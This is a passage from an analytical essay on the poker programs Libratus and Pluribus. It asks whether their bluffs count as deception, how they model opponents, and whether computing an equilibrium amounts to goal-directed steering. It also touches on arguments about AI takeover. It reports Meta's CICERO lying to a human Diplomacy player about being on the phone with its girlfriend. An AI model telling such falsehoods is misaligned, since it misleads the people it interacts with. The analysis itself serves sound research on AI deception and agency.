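The traditional philosophical definition is narrower. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns this into a test for AI systems, using an approach that Ward and colleagues developed. One agent deceives another about a claim if three things are true:

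1. The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
2. The second agent has a false belief about the claim.
3. The first agent does not believe the claim.

An agent intends a result if that result is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The paper illustrates this with a war game in which a defender is either strong or weak and can defend or retreat. The other side attacks only if it sees a retreat, so a weak defender does not retreat. It would retreat if the other side were never going to attack, so it defends in order to prevent an attack.

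A bluff passes a similar test in one respect, because there would be no reason to bet a losing hand if opponents were going to give up the pot anyway. It is less clear whether Pluribus's calculations amount to intending the fold. That depends on whether the program steers towards outcomes at all.

The condition about false belief is harder to meet. A player who thinks there is a 3/4 chance that a card is a King does not quite believe that it is one. Fallis and Lewis use poker to make this point against the traditional definition, since a big bet can create enough doubt to make an opponent fold without convincing them of anything. Video of a professional folding to a bluff by Pluribus would not show whether they felt sure that it had a strong hand, which would be a false belief, or folded because the odds were poor, which would not require one.

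The program's method also makes it hard to argue that it intends to create a false belief. Pluribus plans its bets assuming that opponents can respond to its whole range. A human bluffer may hope to fool the other player, but this calculation doesn't require anyone to be wrong about the program's strategy.

Pluribus therefore deceives its opponents by most of the signal-based definitions, and probably by the one that Park and colleagues use. The case is much weaker if deception requires an intention to create false beliefs. Sobel points out that when a player with private information acts at random in the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and the opponent can see the action, the strategy is typically deceptive. Almost any competent poker player would therefore count as deceptive, just as a firefly does under Skyrms's definition, so we learn little about Pluribus in particular from the signal-based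 result.

### Whether consent matters

Everyone who plays poker knows that the others may bluff. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay about signals that receivers have learned to expect, quotes a business executive who asks, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" Agreeing to the rules of poker does not change the odds. When the card is a Jack, Player 2's probability that it is the King still rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the bluff misleads Player 2 as much as it would without consent.

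Consent matters more for whether a bluff wrongs anyone. The professionals had agreed to a game in which misleading bets are normal, and they made such bets themselves. A lie in Sobel's sense also requires a statement with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false. A bet of 500 chips is not a lie in this sense because it does not state that the player has a good hand.

The agreement covers only what the rules allow. Ferguson and Ferguson mention a California casino where someone watched the cards through a hole in the ceiling and passed the information to a player. The other players had accepted the risk of bluffs, but not of someone spying on the cards.

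Park and colleagues describe a case involving AI that also falls outside the rules. CICERO, a program from Meta, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. After a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. People who play Diplomacy accept that others may betray them, but they do not obviously agree to be told falsehoods about the world outside the game. Pluribus could not have done anything similar, because it could only fold, call or raise. A rule that puts both programs in the same risk category because both can deceive would not account for this difference.

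## What the programs knew about their opponents

Libratus and Pluribus beat professional players while learning almost nothing about how each of them erred. Poker researchers usually mean that kind of learning by "opponent modelling", but the term can also mean inferring which cards an opponent may hold or allowing for strategies an opponent might adopt. Both programs did these two things constantly.

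### Cards, strategies and habits

When a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus weighted each pair of cards the opponent could hold by how often its own blueprint strategy would have played that pair the same way. Pluribus made a similar calculation when it searched. Both programs estimated an opponent's hidden cards from the betting, but they based those estimates on their own strategy, so two people who made the same bets would have produced the same estimates.

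In the Kuhn poker equilibrium described earlier, Player 2 calls a bet with the Queen one time in three, whoever the opponent is. Player 2 puts the probability that Player 1 holds the King at 3/4. If Player 1 is a beginner who never bluffs, the true probability is 1, and calling loses one chip more than folding. If Player 1 bets every Jack, the probability is 1/2, and Player 2 would do better by one chip on average to call every time.

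The programs also allowed for opponents who might play differently from the blueprint. Pluribus's search lets every player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, and Libratus's safe subgame solving guards against any strategy. These precautions are the same whoever the opponents are.

Brown and Sandholm write that Pluribus "does not adapt to the observed tendencies of the opponents". The professionals kept fixed aliases for 12 days, so they could study each other and the program, but Pluribus made no use of the same information about them. Brown and Sandholm write of the earlier program that "to a first approximation, Libratus did not perform opponent exploitation", a qualification they include because of its self-improver.

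### What Libratus learned from the professionals' bets

*Science*'s summary of the Libratus paper lists "learning from its opponent" among the program's methods. This is true in the narrow sense that the overnight repairs drew on which bet sizes the four professionals used most, but they did not draw on whether the professionals bluffed too much or folded too easily. Brown and Sandholm wrote that the program used the humans' ability to find its potential weaknesses, and that the repairs work against all opponents.

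The riskier form of the repair, which left out the standard bet size, comes closer to exploitation, as the makers concede. Its calculation assumes that an opponent who bets will always bet the new size, with strong and weak hands alike. If a professional had bet this size with all kinds of hands for a week and then begun to save it for strong ones, Libratus would have called too often using this response. That is why Libratus used such a response only when the opponent chose that size most of the time.

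In that case Libratus's play did depend on its opponent, but only through a single frequency, and the program still computed its response as an equilibrium of a slightly different game. This seems to count as a small amount of opponent modelling. Nobody has published how often Libratus used the riskier form, so the share of the winnings that came from it is unknown, but nothing suggests that it decided the match.

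### Why exploiting a weakness is risky

In the earlier example, a rock-paper-scissors player throws Rock half the time, and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Always throwing Paper wins an average of a quarter of a point per round against this player, while the equilibrium strategy breaks even. But the player may notice and switch to Scissors, or may have overplayed Rock to set up that switch. Always throwing Paper then loses a full point per round, so one such round cancels four rounds of average winnings.

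The exploiter could reduce the risk by always throwing Paper in only a third of the rounds and playing the equilibrium in the rest. That cuts both the profit and the possible loss to a third. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, describe a better compromise, the restricted Nash response. The computer solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model of their habits with probability p and is free to do anything otherwise. If p is 0, the answer is an equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is the best response to the model. In the example, setting p to 0.8 gives a strategy of Paper two-thirds of the time, Rock one-third of the time, and no Scissors:

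| Strategy | Points per round against the Rock-heavy opponent | Points per round against a worst-case opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Always Paper in a third of rounds, equilibrium in the rest | 1/12 | −1/3 |
| Restricted Nash response | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| Always Paper | 1/4 | −1 |

The restricted response earns two-thirds of the maximum profit with a third of the risk. It does better than the simple mixture because it drops Scissors, the worst throw against this opponent, and keeps enough Rock to limit the damage if the opponent switches to Scissors. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy that is equally or less exploitable can earn more against the model.

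### Programs built to exploit

Poker programs exploited their opponents' habits before any could play near-equilibrium poker at a professional level. According to *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), programs that Darse Billings and colleagues described in 1998 and 2002 kept statistics on each opponent and used them in hand-written decision rules. Such a program can profit from an opponent who folds too often, but its designers have to decide in advance which habits to count.

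Johanson and colleagues tested how well exploitation works when the program has far more data than any human match would provide. They typically recorded five million hands of limit hold'em by each of seven programs, built a model of each one, and computed counter-strategies. They then played every counter-strategy against all seven programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium. The most exploitable program was A60, a failed earlier experiment. The results for the counter-strategies aimed at A60, in mbb/game, were:

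| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 |

The best response to A60 won more than twenty times as much from it as the near-equilibrium program did, but lost heavily to every other opponent. Best responses were so specialised that all six aimed at other programs lost to A60, one of the weakest players in the test. The restricted response won about a quarter as much from A60 as the best response did, and roughly broke even against the others. It still did worse than the near-equilibrium program against every opponent except A60, so a player needs to know which opponent it is facing, or find out quickly.

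A program that doesn't know its opponent can start with several counter-strategies and shift towards whichever is winning. Johanson and colleagues tried this with four counter-strategies in matches of 1,000 hands. Against two programs that other groups had developed independently, a team of restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, while a team of best responses did poorly.

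The Alberta group's Polaris also combined several strategies and could choose among them during a match. In 2007 it played four 500-hand matches of limit hold'em against a pair of professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. It won one, tied one and lost two. Polaris switched between styles in one of the matches it lost and used fixed near-equilibrium strategies in the other three. In 2008 a stronger version that was better at choosing among its strategies beat six professionals by 195 big blinds over 6,000 hands, or about 32 mbb/game.

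These matches provide little evidence about whether adapting helped. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a typical player with an edge of 10 mbb/game in this form of poker needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. By the same reasoning, a player with an edge of 32 mbb/game would need nearly 100,000 hands. Polaris's matches used paired deals, which cancel some of the luck, but 6,000 hands is still a small sample.

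### Risking only the opponent's gifts

A restricted response can still lose a limited amount to a clever opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set a stricter standard, under which the player should never expect to get less than the equilibrium guarantees. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) reports that the same pair had conjectured in an earlier paper that no exploitative program could meet this standard. Their 2015 solution was to count the opponent's "gifts". *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) summarises the rule as tracking the profit from the opponent's mistakes and risking at most that amount.

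In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who always throws Rock gives no gifts, because every throw breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy. A safe player therefore has nothing to risk and can never switch to Paper, however long the run of Rocks. The fourth gesture described earlier loses to the other three, so each time the opponent throws it, the equilibrium player gains a point and can risk that point by throwing Paper for one round. Poker players make many mistakes that, like the fourth gesture, lose to the equilibrium strategy, so safe exploitation is possible in poker.

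Brown and Sandholm describe this conservative family of techniques as the only exception to the rule that players who exploit others can be exploited themselves. Sandholm helped invent it, so Libratus's makers plainly knew of a safe version. The number of samples required was another obstacle. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing methods of exploitation needed too many to compete with human ability outside small games.

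### What newer adaptive programs add

Six years later, *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) still described the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited". Work since then has made exploiting opponents safer and more flexible, mostly in very small games.

The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) counts how often its opponent takes each action in broad types of situation. It computes a restricted response to a habit only when the statistics clearly separate that habit from equilibrium play. Before playing the response, it calculates exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's profit but cannot push its expected loss past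 the limit.

Li and Huang tested the method mainly in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards, two betting rounds and 288 decision points. Against 24 scripted opponents, over 800 hands each, the program ended up winning 0.21 chips a hand more than an equilibrium strategy guarantees, out of a possible 1.17. No strategy it played was exploitable for more than the budget of 0.15. They also tested it against an opponent designed to trap it by showing an obvious weakness and then switching to the best reply. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand on average, compared with 1.25 for a version without the budget.

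The same experiments support Brown and Sandholm's point about samples. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time when the equilibrium frequency is 10%, the program needs about 1,000 observations of that type of situation to detect the difference reliably. A match of 800 hands provides only tens of such observations. Among 12 opponents whose errors were spread thinly over many decisions, the program found an exploitable error in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. No-limit hold'em has far more situations, and nobody can calculate the worst-case opponent there exactly, so the safety check would also have to be approximate.

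Hidden cards worsen the shortage of information about opponents, since someone who folds never shows their cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much a program can learn from hands that reach a showdown. It requires every strategy, including those played only to gather information, to keep its worst-case value above a fixed minimum.

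Murgoci and colleagues train their program in advance so that it needs less data during a match. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to process the full record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trains against many flawed players, such as a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time. In Leduc hold'em it won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the scripted players it had trained against, and 0.54 when the researchers hid the record of earlier hands. Against scripted players that were new to it, the figures were 1.16 and 0.52. About half of its winnings came from adapting to the opponent. The program also lost only narrowly to an equilibrium player, though the Cepheus matches showed that such a result is weak evidence of safety.

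The scripted players had large and mostly constant faults, whereas a professional changes style when a weakness starts to cost money. To handle such changes, *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the program a limited allowance for departing from its fixed strategy over a whole session. The program estimates whether to use some of the allowance now or save it for a better chance, and returns to the fixed strategy if the opponent's recent play stops matching the longer record. In Leduc hold'em, the program took 78% of the valuable opportunities that came late in a session when it planned ahead, compared with 63% when it considered only the current decision. In a separate test on recorded hands from players it had not seen, a simpler version that counted past actions predicted 58% of the players' choices, compared with 50% for a prediction that ignored each player's history.

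Researchers have made less progress on full no-limit hold'em. *CEO-Poker*, an undergraduate thesis (Li 2026), describes a program that shifts between a cautious strategy and an exploitative one. It did not beat Slumbot, a public program that plays close to equilibrium, but it won more than Slumbot did from clearly flawed opponents.

### Strategic skill without reading people

Libratus would have started its Pittsburgh match with the same blueprint against any four specialists, and only the choice of overnight repairs would have differed. Pluribus would have played the same strategy against any professionals. Both programs reached the top level of poker without modeling how any individual opponent thinks, which shows that a high degree of strategic skill does not require such a model.

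Learning how particular people err, and how to profit from it, is an ability with obvious uses in sales, fraud or politics. Libratus and Pluribus never had this ability, so their record cannot help show whether it stays confined to the task that produced it. The newer adaptive programs have a little of it, but they learned it mainly by playing scripted opponents in toy games, where the habits to be learned are ones such as raising too often with a Jack.

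## Whether computing an equilibrium is steering towards an outcome

Libratus and Pluribus steer towards an outcome, but only in a narrow sense. When they compute a strategy, they compare actions by how many chips each would win in a single hand. They don't compare actions this way when they just read one from the blueprint, and their calculations stop at the end of the hand. One could still reasonably argue that computing an equilibrium is a different kind of ability from steering. That dispute is partly about words and partly about how the programs behave.

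### The case for a difference in kind

The argument goes as follows:

1. An agent that steers favours some state of the world, and chooses actions because it predicts they will bring that state about.
2. A program that computes an equilibrium looks for strategies that are consistent with one another, so that no player gains by changing alone. It does not look for a favoured state.
3. An equilibrium strategy is good or bad as a whole. A single action taken from it need not be the best way to bring anything about.
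4. A steering agent acts differently when its predictions change, but an equilibrium player treats every opponent alike.

Self-play supports the point about consistency. When CFR solves Kuhn poker, it uses the same method to improve both players' strategies, although whatever one player wins the other loses. Under the resulting strategies, Player 1 loses an average of one-eighteenth of a chip per hand, a result nobody chose as a target. It is therefore hard to say that the computation steers towards a win for either player.

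Brown and Sandholm (2017) write in their paper on Libratus that "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played". For example, a bluff is worth less if opponents know that the player bluffs too much. Choosing a route to the airport is different, because a back road is just as fast however often a driver takes it. In equilibrium, the actions a player mixes between earn the same on average, so bluffing with the Jack earns no more than passing. We therefore can't explain a single bluff by saying that it was likely to bring a better result.

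### The case for sameness

The opposing argument starts from what the programs calculate:

1. The regret for an action is a difference between two payoffs, and the payoffs are chips.
2. Search during play works out what would follow from each action, and raises the probability of those that lead to more chips.
3. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is one with the highest guaranteed payoff.
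4. Choosing whatever scores highest on a measure of results is steering.

Libratus plays a two-player zero-sum game, where two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when each gives its player the highest possible guarantee. Finding consistent strategies is therefore the same computation as finding the most that each player can be sure of winning, which largely resolves the point about consistency.

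With six players, computing an equilibrium is different from steering towards a good result, because playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. Brown and Sandholm were not trying to find an equilibrium when they made Pluribus, and its algorithm might not reach one. They describe its self-play in terms of results and don't mention consistency between strategies, writing that it determines which actions "lead to better outcomes against earlier versions of its strategy".

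A program can also steer towards an outcome by choosing a whole strategy. Suppose a tax office audits one return in fifty at random to discourage cheating. Many of the audits cost more than they recover, but the office chose that rate to raise revenue. Similarly, Pluribus uses results to choose a plan covering every hand it could hold, then selects its action from that plan by a random draw.

The point that these programs treat all opponents alike is harder to answer. A player who maximises a guaranteed result has good reason to do this, since the worst possible opponent is the same whoever sits down. But such a player is not acting on a prediction about the actual opponent. Similarly, someone who carries an umbrella every day aims to stay dry but does not use weather predictions to do so.

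### Three test cases

Suppose the programmers reverse every payoff before training, so that losing a chip counts as winning one. Betting would disappear from Kuhn poker because it would never do better than passing. The opponent could always respond to a bet by folding, which loses a chip and so counts as a gain. Both players could pass with every card, and the player with the lower card would come out ahead. The King's automatic bet and the Jack's bluff both depend on which outcomes the payoffs reward, as we would expect if the computation steers by the payoffs.

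If the programmers reverse the payoffs only after training, the blueprint doesn't change. A program that played from the blueprint alone would keep winning chips, and so would do badly under the reversed payoffs.

Suppose Player 2 in Kuhn poker folds to every bet but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy described earlier then wins Player 1 a ninth of a chip per hand, but Player 1 could win a whole chip every hand by betting with every card. A player who wanted to win as much as possible from this opponent would soon switch.

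Pluribus would keep its mix, and Libratus would do much the same, because neither program tracks how often an opponent folds. Both adjust to the cards and bets within a hand, but not to an opponent's habits.

A poker player might have a chance to win by means outside the rules, such as seeing an opponent's cards reflected in a window or using a fault in the casino's software to add chips to their own stack. A human might notice the opportunity, and an unscrupulous one might take it. The program can only fold, call or raise, and its model of the world is a tree of possible cards and bets. Because it has no way to represent the opportunity, it cannot reject it as cheating either.

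This last case shows that the programs have little to steer with. They could still be steering, just as a driver who knows only the roads on her map steers when she chooses between them.

### Computing, looking up and searching

The answer depends partly on which stage of the program's work we consider. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, distinguishes two kinds of process in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one at the end, so only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world, and every step matters.

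Computing the blueprint is mostly selection, because playing billions of simulated hands badly does no harm as long as the final strategy is good. It differs from Demski's standard case of selection, where the quality of an option does not depend on what the process tried before. In self-play, each action's score depends on the strategies that earlier iterations produced.

The program compares nothing when it looks up an action in the blueprint. Demski quotes a machine learning paper that makes a similar point about a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because someone designed it to, but does not search for ways to do so. The blueprint is also a product of optimisation that does not itself optimise. Unlike a bottle cap, it takes in information and its output depends on that information, which puts it closer to a thermostat in Demski's rough ranking of control processes.

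Search during play combines selection and control. Demski says that a game-playing program is best viewed as a controller when it plays a real game against a person, and as a selection process when it searches the game tree. A chess program considers many moves but cannot take back the one it plays. Pluribus does the same with plans that cover every hand it could hold.

In a control process, earlier choices also affect which options are available later. For the poker programs, this is true within a hand but not between hands, because every hand began with equal stacks. A human professional might make a bad bluff on purpose and show the cards, hoping opponents will call too often for the rest of the evening. Neither program could find such a plan, because each hand is a complete game in its calculations.

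### Goals as aids to prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions some arguments about dangerous AI, illustrates steering towards an outcome with a rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever for food when it hears a note. The experimenter moves the rat six steps away from the lever. If the rat is only repeating movements, it will walk three steps and paw the air. If we expect it to walk six steps and press the lever, we are treating it as an agent that wants food.

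Poker programs face a similar situation when an opponent bets an unusual amount. A program that rounds a $150 bet to $100 and plays its usual reply is like the rat that walks three steps. A program that solves a new subgame that includes the $150 bet is like the rat that walks six. Libratus did both, depending on how far the hand had gone.

If we assume that Libratus is trying to win chips, we can also predict that it will never fold the best possible hand. But we would wrongly predict that it will start bluffing constantly against someone who always folds. We predict its play better by assuming that it is trying to get the best result it can guarantee. Dennett's approach therefore supports ascribing a goal to Libratus, but a more cautious one than winning as much as possible.

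MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular payoff, at whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. It is the improvement in the average logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the actual choice. A mouse that can go left or right and always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19.

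A system that chooses among all its options with equal probability scores zero for goal-directedness, whatever the payoff. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose this way, so a player who follows it scores zero, as if they were not trying to do anything.

The same method gives a score for Player 1's opening move in the Kuhn equilibrium. With either the Jack or the King, betting earns as much as passing against an equilibrium opponent, so knowing that Player 1 wants chips does not help to predict the move. With the Queen, passing earns more, and Player 1 always passes. The score is 0.23, a third of the maximum, even though no other strategy could win more against this opponent.

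Against the opponent who folds to every bet, Player 1's opening strategy wins less than a coin toss between betting and passing would. It still scores about 0.15, because reliably doing badly also raises the score. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant of the measure that would make this score negative. They also warn that a system's scores can change under new conditions. Here, changing the opponent is enough to make a strategy that looked directed towards winning chips look directed towards losing them.

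The score also depends on what we count as the decision. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player has to announce a mix of throws, and the opponent then gives the best possible reply. If the decision is which mix to announce, equal probabilities are the only choice that avoids losing on average. A player that always chooses them gets the maximum score, because it always takes the uniquely best option. The same player is not goal-directed at all if we count each throw as a decision.

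Much of the disagreement depends on whether people consider the program's single actions, which look like random choices that earn no more than the alternatives, or its whole strategy, which looks like it was chosen because it has the best payoff.

### Systems that correct and adapt

Another possible test, besides prediction, is whether the program is an optimizing system. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines this as a system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so if disturbed. One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program still reaches the same answer.

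In two-player zero-sum games, CFR can recover from interference during training. If someone overwrote the regret totals halfway through, later iterations would gradually outweigh the false numbers, just as they outweigh the regrets from the first random hands. The program would still approach an equilibrium, though perhaps a different one. A finished blueprint has no such correction. If someone changed one row to fold the best possible hand, a program playing from the blueprint would fold it every time that situation came up.

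The target states of CFR are tables of numbers in a computer's memory. Flint's definition can also apply to the match as a whole, including the players. If the organisers had deducted $100,000 from Libratus's lead, it would have won the money back in about 6,800 hands at its average of $14.70 a hand, even though it would not have detected the loss. But Flint also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, so the definition is easy to meet. Stronger systems can withstand more kinds of disturbance. Libratus could withstand bad cards, strange bets and new opponents, but not a change in the rules.

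Flint also asks whether a tiny change would give a system a new target. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the payoff calculation would do this for CFR, but giving a finished blueprint the opposite aim would mean rewriting much of its strategy table.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Flint does not say which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

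Under this definition, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a policy is fixed from changes made afterwards, so it matters whether the programmers reverse the payoffs before or after training. The blueprint therefore counts as an agent together with CFR but not alone. Search during play also seems to qualify, but only in a limited way. If the programmers edited the payoffs that the search uses, it would compute a different plan at its next decision, but it could not detect such a change by itself.

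Libratus's self-improver meets the definition only in part. To check whether a system is adapting because of the effects of its actions, Kenton and colleagues remove those effects and see whether the adaptation stops. The self-improver would have picked the same bet sizes even if Libratus's replies had made no difference to the chips, because it considered only how common and how unfamiliar each size was. The replies it then calculated did depend on the chips, so that part passes the check.

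Another way to check whether a system values something for its own sake is to ask whether it would act the same if that thing led to nothing else. CFR would produce exactly the same strategy if winning chips no longer brought the university publicity or anything else, because it counts only the chips won or lost and ignores what they lead to.

Watching a poker program play can't show whether it is aiming only for chips or for something beyond them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a later result only through an earlier one, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier result as towards the later one. A player who wants chips in order to become rich can look exactly like one who wants only chips. We would have to ask a human player which it was, and might not trust the answer. For Libratus and Pluribus, we can settle the question by examining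 the algorithm.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That seems right for the poker programs. If casinos began awarding pots to the worst hand, the blueprint strategy would not adapt, but Brown and Sandholm could change the payoffs and train a new one.

### Which disagreements are about words

People on both sides should expect the same play in all three test cases. Much of their remaining disagreement is about definitions, which more evidence about poker would not settle. They may disagree about whether Libratus steers by pursuing a guaranteed payoff, or whether steering requires predictions about the actual opponent. They may also disagree about whether "the program" means just the blueprint or includes the months of computation that produced it.

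A similar problem comes up in debates about advanced AI. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls a preference consequentialist if it is about the state of the world after a course of action ends, especially long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes originally wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, believed very capable AI would have only consequentialist preferences. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky uses "consequentialist" more broadly, to include preferences about whole histories of the world.

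In the same exchange, Byrnes points out that we can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from calling it a "utility maximizer" unless we also know what its utility depends on. Any sequence of actions maximises at least one utility function, the one that rewards exactly that sequence. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a related distinction between a system whose behaviour we can describe with a utility function and one that works by optimising a particular function.

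The poker programs avoid this ambiguity because they calculate with an explicit payoff, the number of chips won or lost by the end of the hand. By Byrnes's definition their preferences are purely consequentialist, since the payoff is the same whether the chips came from a bluff or a strong hand. The programs usually calculate only a minute or two into the future, so this is less worrying than it sounds.

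Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether a program adjusts to a particular person, plans beyond the current hand, or can represent an opportunity outside the rules. The answers affect what the program will do, however we describe it.

### A payoff measure without an open-ended goal

A payoff measure is a number that a program uses to compare results. Libratus could win at most its opponent's $20,000 in a hand and could not carry its winnings over to the next, so maximizing its payoff was not an open-ended goal, even though more chips were always better.

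*Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes two things people often confuse when they say an AI system has goals. One is pursuing an end consistently and finding ways around obstacles. The other is having preferences that stay the same in every context and extend beyond the current training episode. The essay argues that a system can pursue an end in this way without having such preferences, and that two well-known accounts of how AI could seize power depend on those preferences.

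Libratus and Pluribus consistently play to win chips, and their searches find responses to unexpected bets. They measure payoff the same way in every hand. But if we treat a hand as an episode, the payoff never includes anything beyond that hand.

Both programs would have played better with more computing power, but neither had any action that could obtain it, and neither program's payoff depended directly on having it.

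The short horizon comes from the game the programmers described, not from the method. In a poker tournament, chips carry over from hand to hand, and a player with a large stack can threaten to knock out players with small ones. With enough computing power, someone could run CFR on a whole tournament, with prize money as the payoff. The resulting strategy would account for the value of chips in later hands and might involve early risks to build up a stack. The algorithm would still need the tournament to end, or an estimate of each player's prospects at some cut-off, because it works back from final payoffs. Libratus and Pluribus never built up chips for later use because the format of their matches gave them no way to do so.

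## Whether the skill left the poker table

Libratus and Pluribus never did anything except play poker. Researchers applied the methods behind them to other games, but only by programming the rules of each new game and training a new program to play it. People have also used poker-solving software to study the game, cheat at it and bid for military contracts. If a finished program had begun applying its skill to some other activity, that would suggest the skill was hard to contain, but when researchers reuse a method or customers buy it, we learn mostly about those people.

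### What stayed behind

A blueprint is a table of poker strategies, so it has no entry for a chess position or a price negotiation. Search during play can produce strategies that are not in the table, but the search tree contains only cards and bets.

The finished programs did not even cover all of no-limit hold'em. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* that the superhuman poker programs of the time were generally built for particular chip counts or bet sizes. Retraining them for other amounts took too much computation to do during a game. A human professional can adjust immediately, though imperfectly, after moving to a table with smaller stacks.

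The makers of Libratus nevertheless called their techniques "largely domain independent". A Carnegie Mellon press release, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Inner Workings of Poker Champ AI Revealed* (2017), lists business negotiation, cybersecurity, finance, pricing and military applications as possible uses. (The website added its own summary, which wrongly credits the win to identifying the professionals' playing styles.)

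The core algorithms are not specific to poker. CFR needs only the rules and payoffs of a game, and subgame solving works in any two-player zero-sum game with hidden information. But the working programs also used a lot of poker knowledge, for example in Libratus's choice of bet sizes and the biased blueprints in Pluribus's search. Brown and colleagues later said their next program used "far less domain knowledge than any prior poker AI", which implies that the earlier ones used a good deal.

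### New programs for new games

Four later projects show what researchers kept from the poker programs and what they replaced:

| Program | Games | Uses CFR | Searches during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBeL (2020) | Heads-up no-limit hold'em, Liar's Dice | Yes | Yes |
| Student of Games (2021) | Chess, Go, heads-up no-limit hold'em, Scotland Yard | Yes | Yes |
| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | No | No |
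| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego, Barrage Stratego, Hanabi, dou dizhu | No | Yes |

Brown and his colleagues at Facebook built ReBeL. Pluribus searched only during play, whereas ReBeL also searched during training. The results were used to train one neural network to estimate values and another to suggest strategies. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go in a similar way, but its method assumes that every position has a fixed value, which is not true when players hold hidden cards.

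Brown and colleagues explain their solution with an imaginary referee. Suppose two players each receive one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In the modified game, only the referee may look at the cards. On each turn, a player announces 156 probabilities, one for each action with each possible card. The referee checks the player's real card and picks an action at random according to the probabilities announced for that card. Because both players hear the announcements, both can work out the probability that each player holds each card, which gives 52 probabilities per player, or 104 in total. Neither player knows anything the other does not, yet the best strategies are the same as in the original game. A program can therefore treat the 104 probabilities and the bets so far the way a chess program treats a board position.

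ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had played Libratus, by 165 mbb/game over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29, with a standard error of about 78, so these results do not show that ReBeL was stronger. ReBeL also came close to an equilibrium in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, though it was roughly ten times as exploitable as a table-based version of CFR, which is still practical in a game that small. Generating ReBeL's training data took up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each, whereas a single server computed Pluribus's blueprint.

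Several of DeepStack's makers went on to build Student of Games, which Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) present as one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Its search alternates between running CFR on a small tree of possible continuations and adding new branches where play seems most likely to go. The researchers tested it on chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive around London and see his location only on certain rounds.

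Schmid and colleagues used one algorithm for four games but trained it separately for each, so no single trained system played all four. Training took 3 million steps for chess, 1 million for Go, up to 1.1 million for poker and up to 17 million for Scotland Yard. For poker, they also cut the possible bets from about 20,000 to four or five.

Student of Games beat the public poker program Slumbot by 7 mbb/game over 3.1 million hands, with a 95% margin of error of 3. It won 55% of its Scotland Yard games against the best existing program, even when that program ran 10 million simulations per search. In Go it won only two of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that generality made it weaker at Go, because CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden. ReBeL, a less general system, had beaten Slumbot by 45 mbb/game, although the two programs may have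 faced different versions of it.

### Stratego without the poker algorithm

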